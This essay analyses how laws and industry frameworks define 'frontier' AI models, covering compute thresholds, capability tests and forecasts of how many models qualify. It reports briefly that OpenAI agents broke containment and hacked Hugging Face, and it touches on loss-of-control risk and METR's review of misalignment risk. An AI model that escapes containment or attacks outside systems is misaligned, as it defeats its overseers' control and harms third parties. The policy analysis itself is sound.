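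### Models that competitors can't test

A developer usually has to decide before launch whether to write a system card. At that point, outside testers have had little or no access to the new model, and Epoch AI can't score it until there are enough results. The developer can run the benchmarks itself and compare its results with the scores its rivals have published, but testers often get different results for the same model. In one case, Epoch averaged 0.55 over 16 runs and could not match the scores others had reported. It blamed differences in settings, which testers often fail to disclose.

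A developer cannot compare its model with one that a rival hasn't released. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. Outsiders knew from this that the model existed and was very good at mathematics, but OpenAI could not have run benchmarks on it to find out whether one of its own models was better.

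Unreleased models cause no problem under the July clause, because it compares a model only with released ones, and the Forum considers only models in wide use. The AI Act seems to have a similar limit, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The Seoul definition has no such exception. The signatories most likely had public models in mind, but they wrote only "the most advanced models", so a company with a stronger model in its laboratory could argue that its latest release doesn't match the best one in existence.

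## The case for a fixed threshold instead of a comparison

A developer that compares its model with the industry's best needs its rivals' results and an agreed way of ranking models, and the outcome can depend on what else is released that week. If a law instead uses a fixed threshold, such as covering every model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the developer only has to count its own operations, and a rival's launch can't change the total.

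The developer can also do the sum early. For a language model, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 450 billion such parameters and 27 trillion tokens takes about 7.3 × 10^25 operations. The developer has to settle both numbers before it starts, because they determine how many chips it needs and for how long. Nobody knows at that stage whether the finished model will beat everyone else's.

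California's legislature put much of this reasoning into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the officials who review its definitions to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied early, but it is hard for outsiders to verify unless developers publish their training compute. OpenAI, for example, did not do so for GPT-4.5.

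The legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A high compute threshold spares many of them, since few companies can afford such a training run, but the legislators also added a revenue test. An earlier draft set it at $100 million a year to spare startups, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The final law sets it at $500 million.

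### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model is a frontier model, although neither stage alone would have exceeded the threshold.

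The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card counts if it contains the required information. A model is not exempt because it is less capable than the company's best model or the industry's best.

The word "substantially" still leaves developers some discretion. Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. The word "significant" in the White House commitments left companies the same sort of judgment, but a company now has to write its rule down in advance.

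The report's required contents depend on the developer's revenue. A frontier developer below the $500 million threshold only has to give a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. It could comply without publishing any safety results. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework.

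"Catastrophic" also has a fixed threshold. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The duty does not cover tests for bias, false statements or everyday jailbreaks, which filled much of the GPT-4.5 card.

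The threshold for reporting incidents is also high. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader bill.

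A large developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for models it keeps inside the company. Its published safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see the results. The developer sends a confidential summary of any such assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

### New York and the European Union

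New York's first definition was more elaborate. As first signed in December 2025, its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act also covered models distilled from those, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

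New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring the Act close to California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a frontier model is now any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the reports match California's in their contents and $500 million tier. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations.

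The simpler definition is easier to apply, but the separate rule for distilled models seems to be gone. SB 53 has no such rule either. It counts the compute used for a model's own training and later modifications, which on a natural reading excludes the compute used to train the larger model from which it was distilled. A distilled model could therefore have much of a frontier model's ability and remain far below the threshold. The original New York text dealt with this problem sensibly, and it is a pity to lose that rule.

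The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact. So in Europe the threshold is a quick way to find candidates, but the final classification depends on capability. California's officials have no comparable power to add a model trained with less compute than the state's threshold.

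### Proposals and federal action in 2026

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the more demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. This may help explain why a compute threshold appeals to legislators, since developers already have the figure they would need to report.

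The federal government took a different route in June, when President Trump signed an executive order calling on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review and the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to a model (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* called the result a de facto licensing scheme. Intervening model by model lets officials respond to what a system can do, but it doesn't let a developer planning its next training run work out where the threshold will be.

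OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would use the European compute figure, combined with a test of the company's size:

| Rule | Compute line | Company size | What happens below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 | Fuller report above $500 million revenue | No duty to report |
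| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | More than 10^26 | Fuller report from $500 million revenue | No duty to report |
| AI Act (EU) | More than 10^25 | None | Commission can designate a model |
| Anthropic's federal proposal | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Possible capability threshold later |

OpenAI wants "mandatory, capability-based" national rules. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that these rules should apply to the handful of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems. In the meantime, OpenAI supports the three state laws, at least two of which use a compute threshold.

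### Frontier models below 10^26

The compute threshold's main weakness is that it may no longer identify frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the article, backslashN noted that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had clarified that the figure includes compute for later training stages, which SB 53 also counts.

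Those models are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic published system cards for many of them, though SB 53 did not require it to. This is awkward for a statute whose drafters wanted it to track "the very most advanced" systems.

Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The training method matters as well as the amount of training, as some of the figures in his article show. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists it for several OpenAI models next to a capability index:

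| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the best first stage of the four models but still scored 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but scored more than 15 points apart. Loss is different from compute, and SB 53's threshold counts reinforcement learning, so unlike loss it takes the second stage into account. But the table makes it hard to believe that a single quantity set before training begins could rank these models correctly. Consistent with this, Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5.

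Better algorithms reduce the compute that a capability requires. If they become *k* times as efficient each year, a capability that needs *C* operations today will need *C* / *k*^*t* after *t* years. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the improvements of 2026 were worth about a factor of three. At that rate, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations before the improvements would take 10^26 with them, and about 3.3 × 10^25 after another year of similar progress. The law could therefore cover the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but not the second.

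Critics had already worried that a sharp threshold would tempt companies to keep their models just below it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* calls this a "regulatory cliff". Going by Kaplan's figures, ordinary efficiency gains could put a company's best models below the threshold even if the company isn't trying to avoid it.

### Whether any model passes the line

Brookings went further than Kaplan and wrote that no current foundation model meets the threshold, which it put several orders of magnitude above current training runs. It also wrote that the law covers about five to eight companies. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold.

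The first statement is almost certainly wrong. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, within a factor of five of the threshold. In 2025 it estimated that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took several times 10^26. Kaplan's wording also suggests that the statement is wrong, because if *most* of the year's Claude models were below the line, some presumably were not. Nesov thought the likely exceptions were the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5.

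Developers rarely publish how much compute they used in training, though, so Epoch AI has to infer it from hardware, training time and whatever else is known. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Nesov first guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training data for each, then revised this to 450 billion and 60. Both sets of assumptions looked reasonable, but by the approximation given earlier, the first comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations and the second to 7.3 × 10^25, so they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

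The number format adds to the uncertainty. Chips can compute with 16-bit numbers or with 8-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise. Nesov noted that 8-bit arithmetic usually runs twice as fast, and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips. SB 53 counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer that switched to 8-bit could cross the threshold using the same chips for the same number of days.

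The developer can still know whether a model is above the threshold and say so, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to a note on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), Anthropic also said the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A law requiring a yes-or-no statement with each release would solve most of the verification problem for readers, though they would still have to trust the developer's calculations.

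### The yearly review

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that nobody expected the 10^26 threshold to last. Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to reassess the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The legislators also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation might then be needed.

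This reply has considerable merit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. A rough threshold is easier to defend in a law that asks for disclosure than in one that bans something.

But the department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope, but the yearly report replaced that power, according to a later analysis for the same California State Assembly committee. Any change now has to go through the legislature. If that takes a year, and Nesov's factor of three is about right, the new number would already be three times too high when it took effect. New York's regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, although rules that implement a statute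 presumably can't replace a number written into it. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, which is quicker.

A threshold low enough to cover an efficient new model will also cover less efficient models that are much weaker, and their developers would have to report on models that may pose no new danger. Anthropic's proposal limits this problem by covering only companies with large revenues or research budgets, but it would leave out a small company with a dangerous model.

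In its annual review, the department must consider how to update "frontier model" so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This still requires the comparison between models that the fixed number was supposed to avoid, but a public body makes it openly once a year, and developers have a fixed rule to plan around until the next change. That is better than letting each company choose its comparator on launch day, provided the legislature acts on the department's recommendations.

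In November 2026, California published recommendations from a separate expert review. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. The headline proposals do not change the 10^26 threshold, but standards for every company would make it matter less.

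### Thresholds based on capability

A fixed threshold can be based on a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, rather than on an amount of compute. This directly addresses the risks a safety report is meant to cover, and it still applies when better algorithms let a model gain that ability with less compute.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has worked this way since April 2025. The plausible-chance test OpenAI cited for GPT-4.1 applies to new and updated deployments, unless an existing safeguards report deals with the risks. OpenAI sets separate High and Critical thresholds for each danger it tracks. Roughly, a model reaches High if it could make known routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones.

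The exception for existing reports indirectly introduces a comparison. Suppose one OpenAI model reaches High in biology, and the company documents its safeguards. Six months later, a second model reaches the same level with the same protections. The clause need not cover the second model, because OpenAI has already addressed the risk. This repeats the argument for the developer reading but applies it to each danger separately, which is more defensible. Under SB 53, both models would need a public report if both had used enough compute.

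The Framework also uses the word "frontier" in its examples of covered deployments, which begin with every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. Later examples include distilled models and small updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. A compute threshold could miss these, but the Framework covers them only if OpenAI notices the gain.

A capability threshold does poorly on California's criteria. A developer can't be sure whether a model meets the threshold until it has trained and tested the model, and the "plausible chance" wording requires a forecast before then. OpenAI makes that forecast itself, and for GPT-4.1 the company published nothing that would let anyone check it.

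On 28 May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was meant to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but gave no new test for what counts as a frontier model. The framework covers the four risks in the EU code: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A year earlier, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, so it appears to have brought manipulation back because of the law.

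The laws therefore set the framework's minimum scope. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover all of its frontier models. For OpenAI, that means every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how it compares with o3 or any Google model. The law also requires the developer to define capability thresholds and then use them to assess the models above the compute threshold.

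The two documents probably differ in legal force too. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, and forbids materially false statements about its compliance. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Those practices may include the plausible-chance test. If OpenAI leaves them out of the legal document, it can presumably drop them without breaking the law.

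A national law based on capability would need somebody to write the thresholds and choose the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, found that the company had specified the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the threshold definitions and measurement methods. Anthropic proposed starting with a compute threshold and perhaps adding a capability threshold later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. Kaplan's account of his own company's models is that the compute needed has been falling quickly.

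## Which releases each definition covers

At release, GPT-4.5 was a frontier model under the Frontier Model Forum's definition but not under the developer reading or the industry reading. The same was true of GPT-4.1, released seven weeks later. The table applies five definitions to these two models, two Meta models from October 2026, and a kind of Claude model that Anthropic has described but not named. Each comparison uses the models public on release day, because that is when a developer has to decide whether to publish a report.

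| Release | Above the developer's own best | Above the industry's best | Equal to or above the industry's best | Beats everything in wide use for 12 months | More than 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | No: behind o1 overall | No: behind o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No: same gap | Yes: far ahead of GPT-4 | Unknown, probably yes: OpenAI gave no figure |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | No: behind o1 and o3-mini in mathematics and science | No: behind Gemini 2.5 Pro | No: same gap | Yes: ahead of Claude 3 Opus | Unknown: OpenAI gave no figure |
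| Muse Wonder (October 2026) | Yes, on Meta's word | No: 14 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 | No: same gap | Yes: an older, weaker Meta model already did | Unknown: Meta gave no figure |
| Muse Wonder Full (October 2026) | Yes, on Meta's word | No: two points behind Opus 5.5 | Unclear: depends on what counts as a match | Yes: same reason | Unknown: Meta gave no figure |
| A 2026 Claude model that advanced the frontier on less compute | Yes, if only public models count | Unknown: Anthropic did not name it | Unknown: same reason | Almost certainly | No, by Anthropic's account |

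On Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4.5's 137 points put it behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 140, as well as o1, according to oaoage.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is the least certain entry in its row. Outside guesses that it used ten times GPT-4's training compute would put it at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI called it "compute-intensive" when announcing GPT-4.1, which also suggests a high figure. There is no good guess for GPT-4.1. Its low price shows that it is cheap to run, but is little evidence of how much compute its training used.

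### The 12-month test for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

To count as a frontier model under the Frontier Model Forum's test, GPT-4.5 had to outperform the models in wide use by 27 February 2024. The best of these were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and, if 19 days on sale to subscribers counts as wide use, Google's Gemini Ultra. Claude 3 Opus came out on 4 March 2024, too late for the GPT-4.5 comparison. GPT-4.1 also had to outperform Claude 3 Opus and an upgraded GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released on 9 April.

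Two benchmarks allow a comparison across all these dates. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science. The scores for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus come from what Anthropic published when it launched Claude 3, and the rest come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1.

| Model | First public | MMLU (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4 | 35.7 |
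| Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | 83.7 | Unknown |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 86.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 90.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 90.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | 80.1 | 50.3 |

GPT-4.5 easily meets this definition. It beat GPT-4 by more than four points on MMLU and by almost 34 on GPQA. Its GPQA lead over GPT-4 Turbo is smaller, since the versions available that winter scored just over 40%, but it is still more than 25 points. GPT-4.1 would also count as frontier, since it beat Claude 3 Opus by 3.4 points on MMLU and 15.9 on GPQA.

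The developers tested under different conditions, which can change scores considerably. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's GPQA score rose from about 46% to 54% when OpenAI used another model to pick out the final answer. An eight-point difference would still leave both models ahead on GPQA, but the margin on MMLU is smaller. Google advertised 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, using a method that drew on 32 attempts at each question, and GPT-4.1 beats that figure by only 0.2 points.

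Two benchmarks are also limited evidence, but Anthropic's index agrees with them for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on the index, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 133 for the upgraded version from that October. It therefore scored higher than good models that were only eight and four months old when it was released.

The test also covers GPT-4.1 mini, which few people would call a frontier model and which OpenAI sold at a fifth of GPT-4.1's price. It beat Claude 3 Opus on both benchmarks, though by less than a point on MMLU. GPT-4.1 nano does not meet the test, because it trailed GPT-4 on MMLU and only equalled Opus on GPQA. If the Forum's definition determined which models needed system cards, OpenAI would probably have had to publish them for two of the three GPT-4.1 models.

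### Meta's two Muse Wonder models

Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the pair "our most capable models" and describes Muse Wonder as a frontier model. In November, Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the leading model's score as 65.

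That 21-point gap overstates how far behind Muse Wonder was at launch, because Fable 5.2 came out four weeks later. Claude Opus 5.5 led on 12 October and scores 58 on the same version of the index. Muse Wonder was 14 points behind it, still too far to count as a match.

Muse Wonder Full is much harder to classify. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that it scored 56 at launch, when Opus 5.5 had 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53. A reasonable person could say that it matched "the most advanced models", the wording in the Seoul commitments and the EU's AI Act, although it was not the industry's best.

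That answer looked wrong fifteen days later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index on 27 October, adding two benchmarks, upgrading three and removing three. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next at 50, so Muse Wonder Full presumably scored 50 or less. That would put it at least seven points behind GPT-6 Astra, which it had led by three before the rebuild, even though neither model had necessarily changed.

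Of the nine tests in the rebuilt index, Opus 5.5 came first on three, GPT-6 Astra on two, and four other models on one each. One of those four was Muse Wonder Full, which had the best score on a knowledge-work test called GDP.pdf. If a developer had to match the industry's best on only one capability, all six models, from five companies, would have been in scope. Only Opus 5.5 would have been in scope under an overall ranking.

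The answer for Meta is clearer under the developer reading, though the evidence is mostly Meta's own statement. Its previous best model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 62 on an older version of the index in early September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Because the version has changed, that score doesn't mean Meta's models got worse. The original Muse Spark, for example, scored 52 in April and 43 on the version in use in August. Meta says it built the Wonder models on larger and stronger base models than Muse Spark 1.3, which makes its claim plausible.

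Releasing two models on the same day causes another problem for the developer reading. If Meta has to compare Muse Wonder only with its earlier releases, the model is in scope. If the comparison includes Muse Wonder Full, Muse Wonder is only Meta's second-best model and is out of scope. A company could therefore avoid documenting the model most of its customers will use by launching a slightly better version the same day for a small group of subscribers.

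The 12-month test can be applied to Muse Wonder without a score for it. In April, the original Muse Spark trailed only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). All three came out in 2026, so Muse Spark had already outscored every model on the index released before October 2025. Meta improved on it three times before releasing the Wonder models.

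Meta trained the models at a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power, so training could well have taken more than 10^26 operations. But a large site can run many jobs at once, and Meta's announcement doesn't give the total number of training operations.

### The Claude models below 10^26

Kaplan did not say which Claude models advanced the frontier on less than 10^26 operations, or whether he meant the industry's frontier or Anthropic's. Under either reading, those models surpassed Anthropic's earlier ones, so the developer column is "yes" as long as the comparison excludes restricted models such as Claude Mythos Preview. The industry columns remain unknown.

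The top model in a well-known public ranking may not have been a frontier model under California law. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fell below the law's threshold and that Opus 5 possibly did too. In early August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) listed Opus 5 first, with 61 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.

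Opus 5 is also hard to classify under the other definitions. It scored one point above both Anthropic's previous best and the industry's previous best on that index. But Anthropic's system card says it is not more capable overall than Fable 5, so by Anthropic's judgment it surpassed neither Anthropic's previous best nor the industry's.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has acknowledged that a 10^26 threshold can miss quite capable models, and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face hacking incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that the 10^25 threshold Anthropic now proposes might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This supports the proposal, though outsiders can't check the comparison without the other companies'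 figures.

### Flagships, leaders and cheaper models

Meta trailed its competitors in 2026, so whether its releases counted as frontier models depended on the definition. Between April and October, it launched the original Muse Spark, versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and then the Wonder models. The developer reading covers all five launches because each improved on Meta's previous best, but the strict industry reading covers none because none took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. The July 2023 White House commitments, which Meta signed, use the strict reading, so they didn't require Meta to report on any of the five, though it did publish a model card for Muse Wonder.

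The strict reading would have covered very few companies that autumn. The leaders on the same index were all Anthropic models: Opus 5 in early August, Fable 5.1 at the start of September, Opus 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only tied with Fable 5.1 in September. Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first soon after its release, so the strict reading would have covered OpenAI if it had used Epoch's index. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would not have been covered on either index.

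The developer reading compares a model only with its developer's other models, so it can cover a weaker model and exempt a stronger one. It covered Muse Wonder, which scored 44 points, because Meta had nothing better. It would exempt a new Claude model that scored 64, because Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had already reached 65, even though the new model would be 20 points above Muse Wonder and much closer to the best model on sale.

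The developer reading also exempts cheap models that may have many more users. By 9 November, Meta had released Muse Ember, which scored 36 on the index, eight points below Muse Wonder. Each of the index's tasks cost 14 cents to run on Muse Ember, against $6.95 on Muse Wonder. The two models were level on AutomationBench-AA, the test of business workflows. A business automating its paperwork would have good reason to choose Muse Ember, yet Meta would not have to report on it.

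A compute threshold sorts models differently. The clearest example is from the last week of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it said was not a 10^26 model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which probably was. If California's law had been in force, it would probably have covered GPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the stronger model by three points on Anthropic's index.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 upgrade and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were each Anthropic's most capable model at release, so the developer reading would have covered all three. A threshold of 10^26 training operations would have exempted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probably the two earlier models as well.

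### How many models pass a compute line

A regulator has to read whatever developers submit, so the number of models above a threshold matters as well as which ones they are. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI's count of 24 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, up from four in 2023. By April 2025 Epoch had found about 30, only two of them above 10^26.

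Kumar and Manning forecast these numbers to 2028. They compared fixed thresholds with a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

They did not extrapolate the counts directly. They first projected how much compute the world will have for AI, and then divided it among models:

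1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Developers spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. The year's largest model takes somewhere between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90% of it, and each smaller size class takes about a tenth as much as the class above. This pattern held from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models.
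5. The simulation draws random models in each size class until it has used up the compute.

Kumar and Manning ran this 1,000 times. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results.

| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total so far | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total so far | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
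| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are cumulative, while the third counts only the models released that year. By the medians, about 17 new models pass 10^26 in 2026 and about 34 in 2028, while about 15 pass the moving threshold in each of those years.

A rough calculation shows why the moving line is so stable. Let *T* be the compute spent on training in a year and *s* the share that goes to the largest model, so that the largest model takes *sT*. Models within a factor of ten of it use about 0.9*T* between them. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is about 0.39 times as big as the largest. Then

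number of models ≈ 0.9*T* / (0.39 × *sT*) ≈ 2.3 / *s*

*T* cancels out, so growth in compute doesn't change the number of models covered. In the forecast, the largest run's share of compute, *s*, is typically about 16%, which gives 14 or 15 models. A share of 40% gives about six, and a share of 6% gives nearly 40. Almost all the uncertainty about how many models the moving line covers comes from how much more compute one developer uses than the rest.

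The projected count stays flat partly because Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute among models as they did before 2024. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were much less steady, at 7, 19, 16 and 11. Kumar and Manning also tested whether their method reproduces past counts, and all the counts fell within the 90% ranges. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which makes the test weaker.

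They warn that the database leaves out less prominent models, which would make their medians too low, and that the counts don't translate directly into legal duties. For example, the EU's rules may exclude image generators but cover a company that modifies someone else's model.

### What later data show

The number of models above 10^25 rose from 24 to 30 in the first three and a half months of 2025. At that rate, it would reach about 44 by the end of the year, close to the median forecast of 45. The count of two models above 10^26 by April was also consistent with the forecast range of 3 to 11 by December. Sexton cites Epoch AI figures of at least 30 models above 10^25 and "only a handful" above 10^26 by June 2025, with projections of 357 and 239, respectively, by 2030.

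The count for 2026 is less certain. Counts like Epoch's rely on outside estimates of compute, which Kaplan said were typically too high for Claude models, so some of the models counted may fall below the 10^26 threshold. He also disclosed that most of the year's Claude models did not reach it, which makes the upper part of the 12-to-38 range look less likely, but a few disclosures from OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI could easily change that.

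The forecast's median estimates for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26, so lowering the threshold tenfold would cover about three times as many models. Covering the extra models may be worthwhile if it means including efficient ones like the unnamed Claude models.

A moving line might mean less work for regulators, but it rises whenever somebody trains a bigger model, so it can stop covering the kinds of models it once covered. Nesov considered a figure of 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5. If that were the largest run anywhere, a line at a tenth of it would be 3 × 10^25, low enough to cover a Claude model at 7 × 10^25. He also guessed that Anthropic's next big model, which it has delayed until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27. The line would then rise to 1.5 × 10^26, above California's, and would no longer cover a new model as capable and efficient as that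 Claude model.

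## Whether a model below the frontier has less to disclose

The definitions exempt different releases, but every exemption assumes that a less capable model needs less documentation. (A compute threshold uses compute as a stand-in for capability.) This assumption suits severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon, because they depend mainly on what a model can do. A model that knows too little virology can't help anyone make a virus, however badly it behaves. The assumption suits failures of behaviour less well, such as giving in to a jailbreak, inventing facts or ignoring a business's instructions. These depend mainly on how the developer trained the model, and a model needs no special ability to insult a customer or leak a password.

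### METR's reason for judging the risk low

The best evidence for the assumption comes from three METR researchers' review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

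Whether a safety finding applies to a weaker model depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well, we can infer little about a weaker model with different training. But if it is safe because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, a weaker model is safe for the same reason, even if its training went badly. This argument from lack of capability will fail first for the strongest model, so a developer with limited testing time should test that model first.

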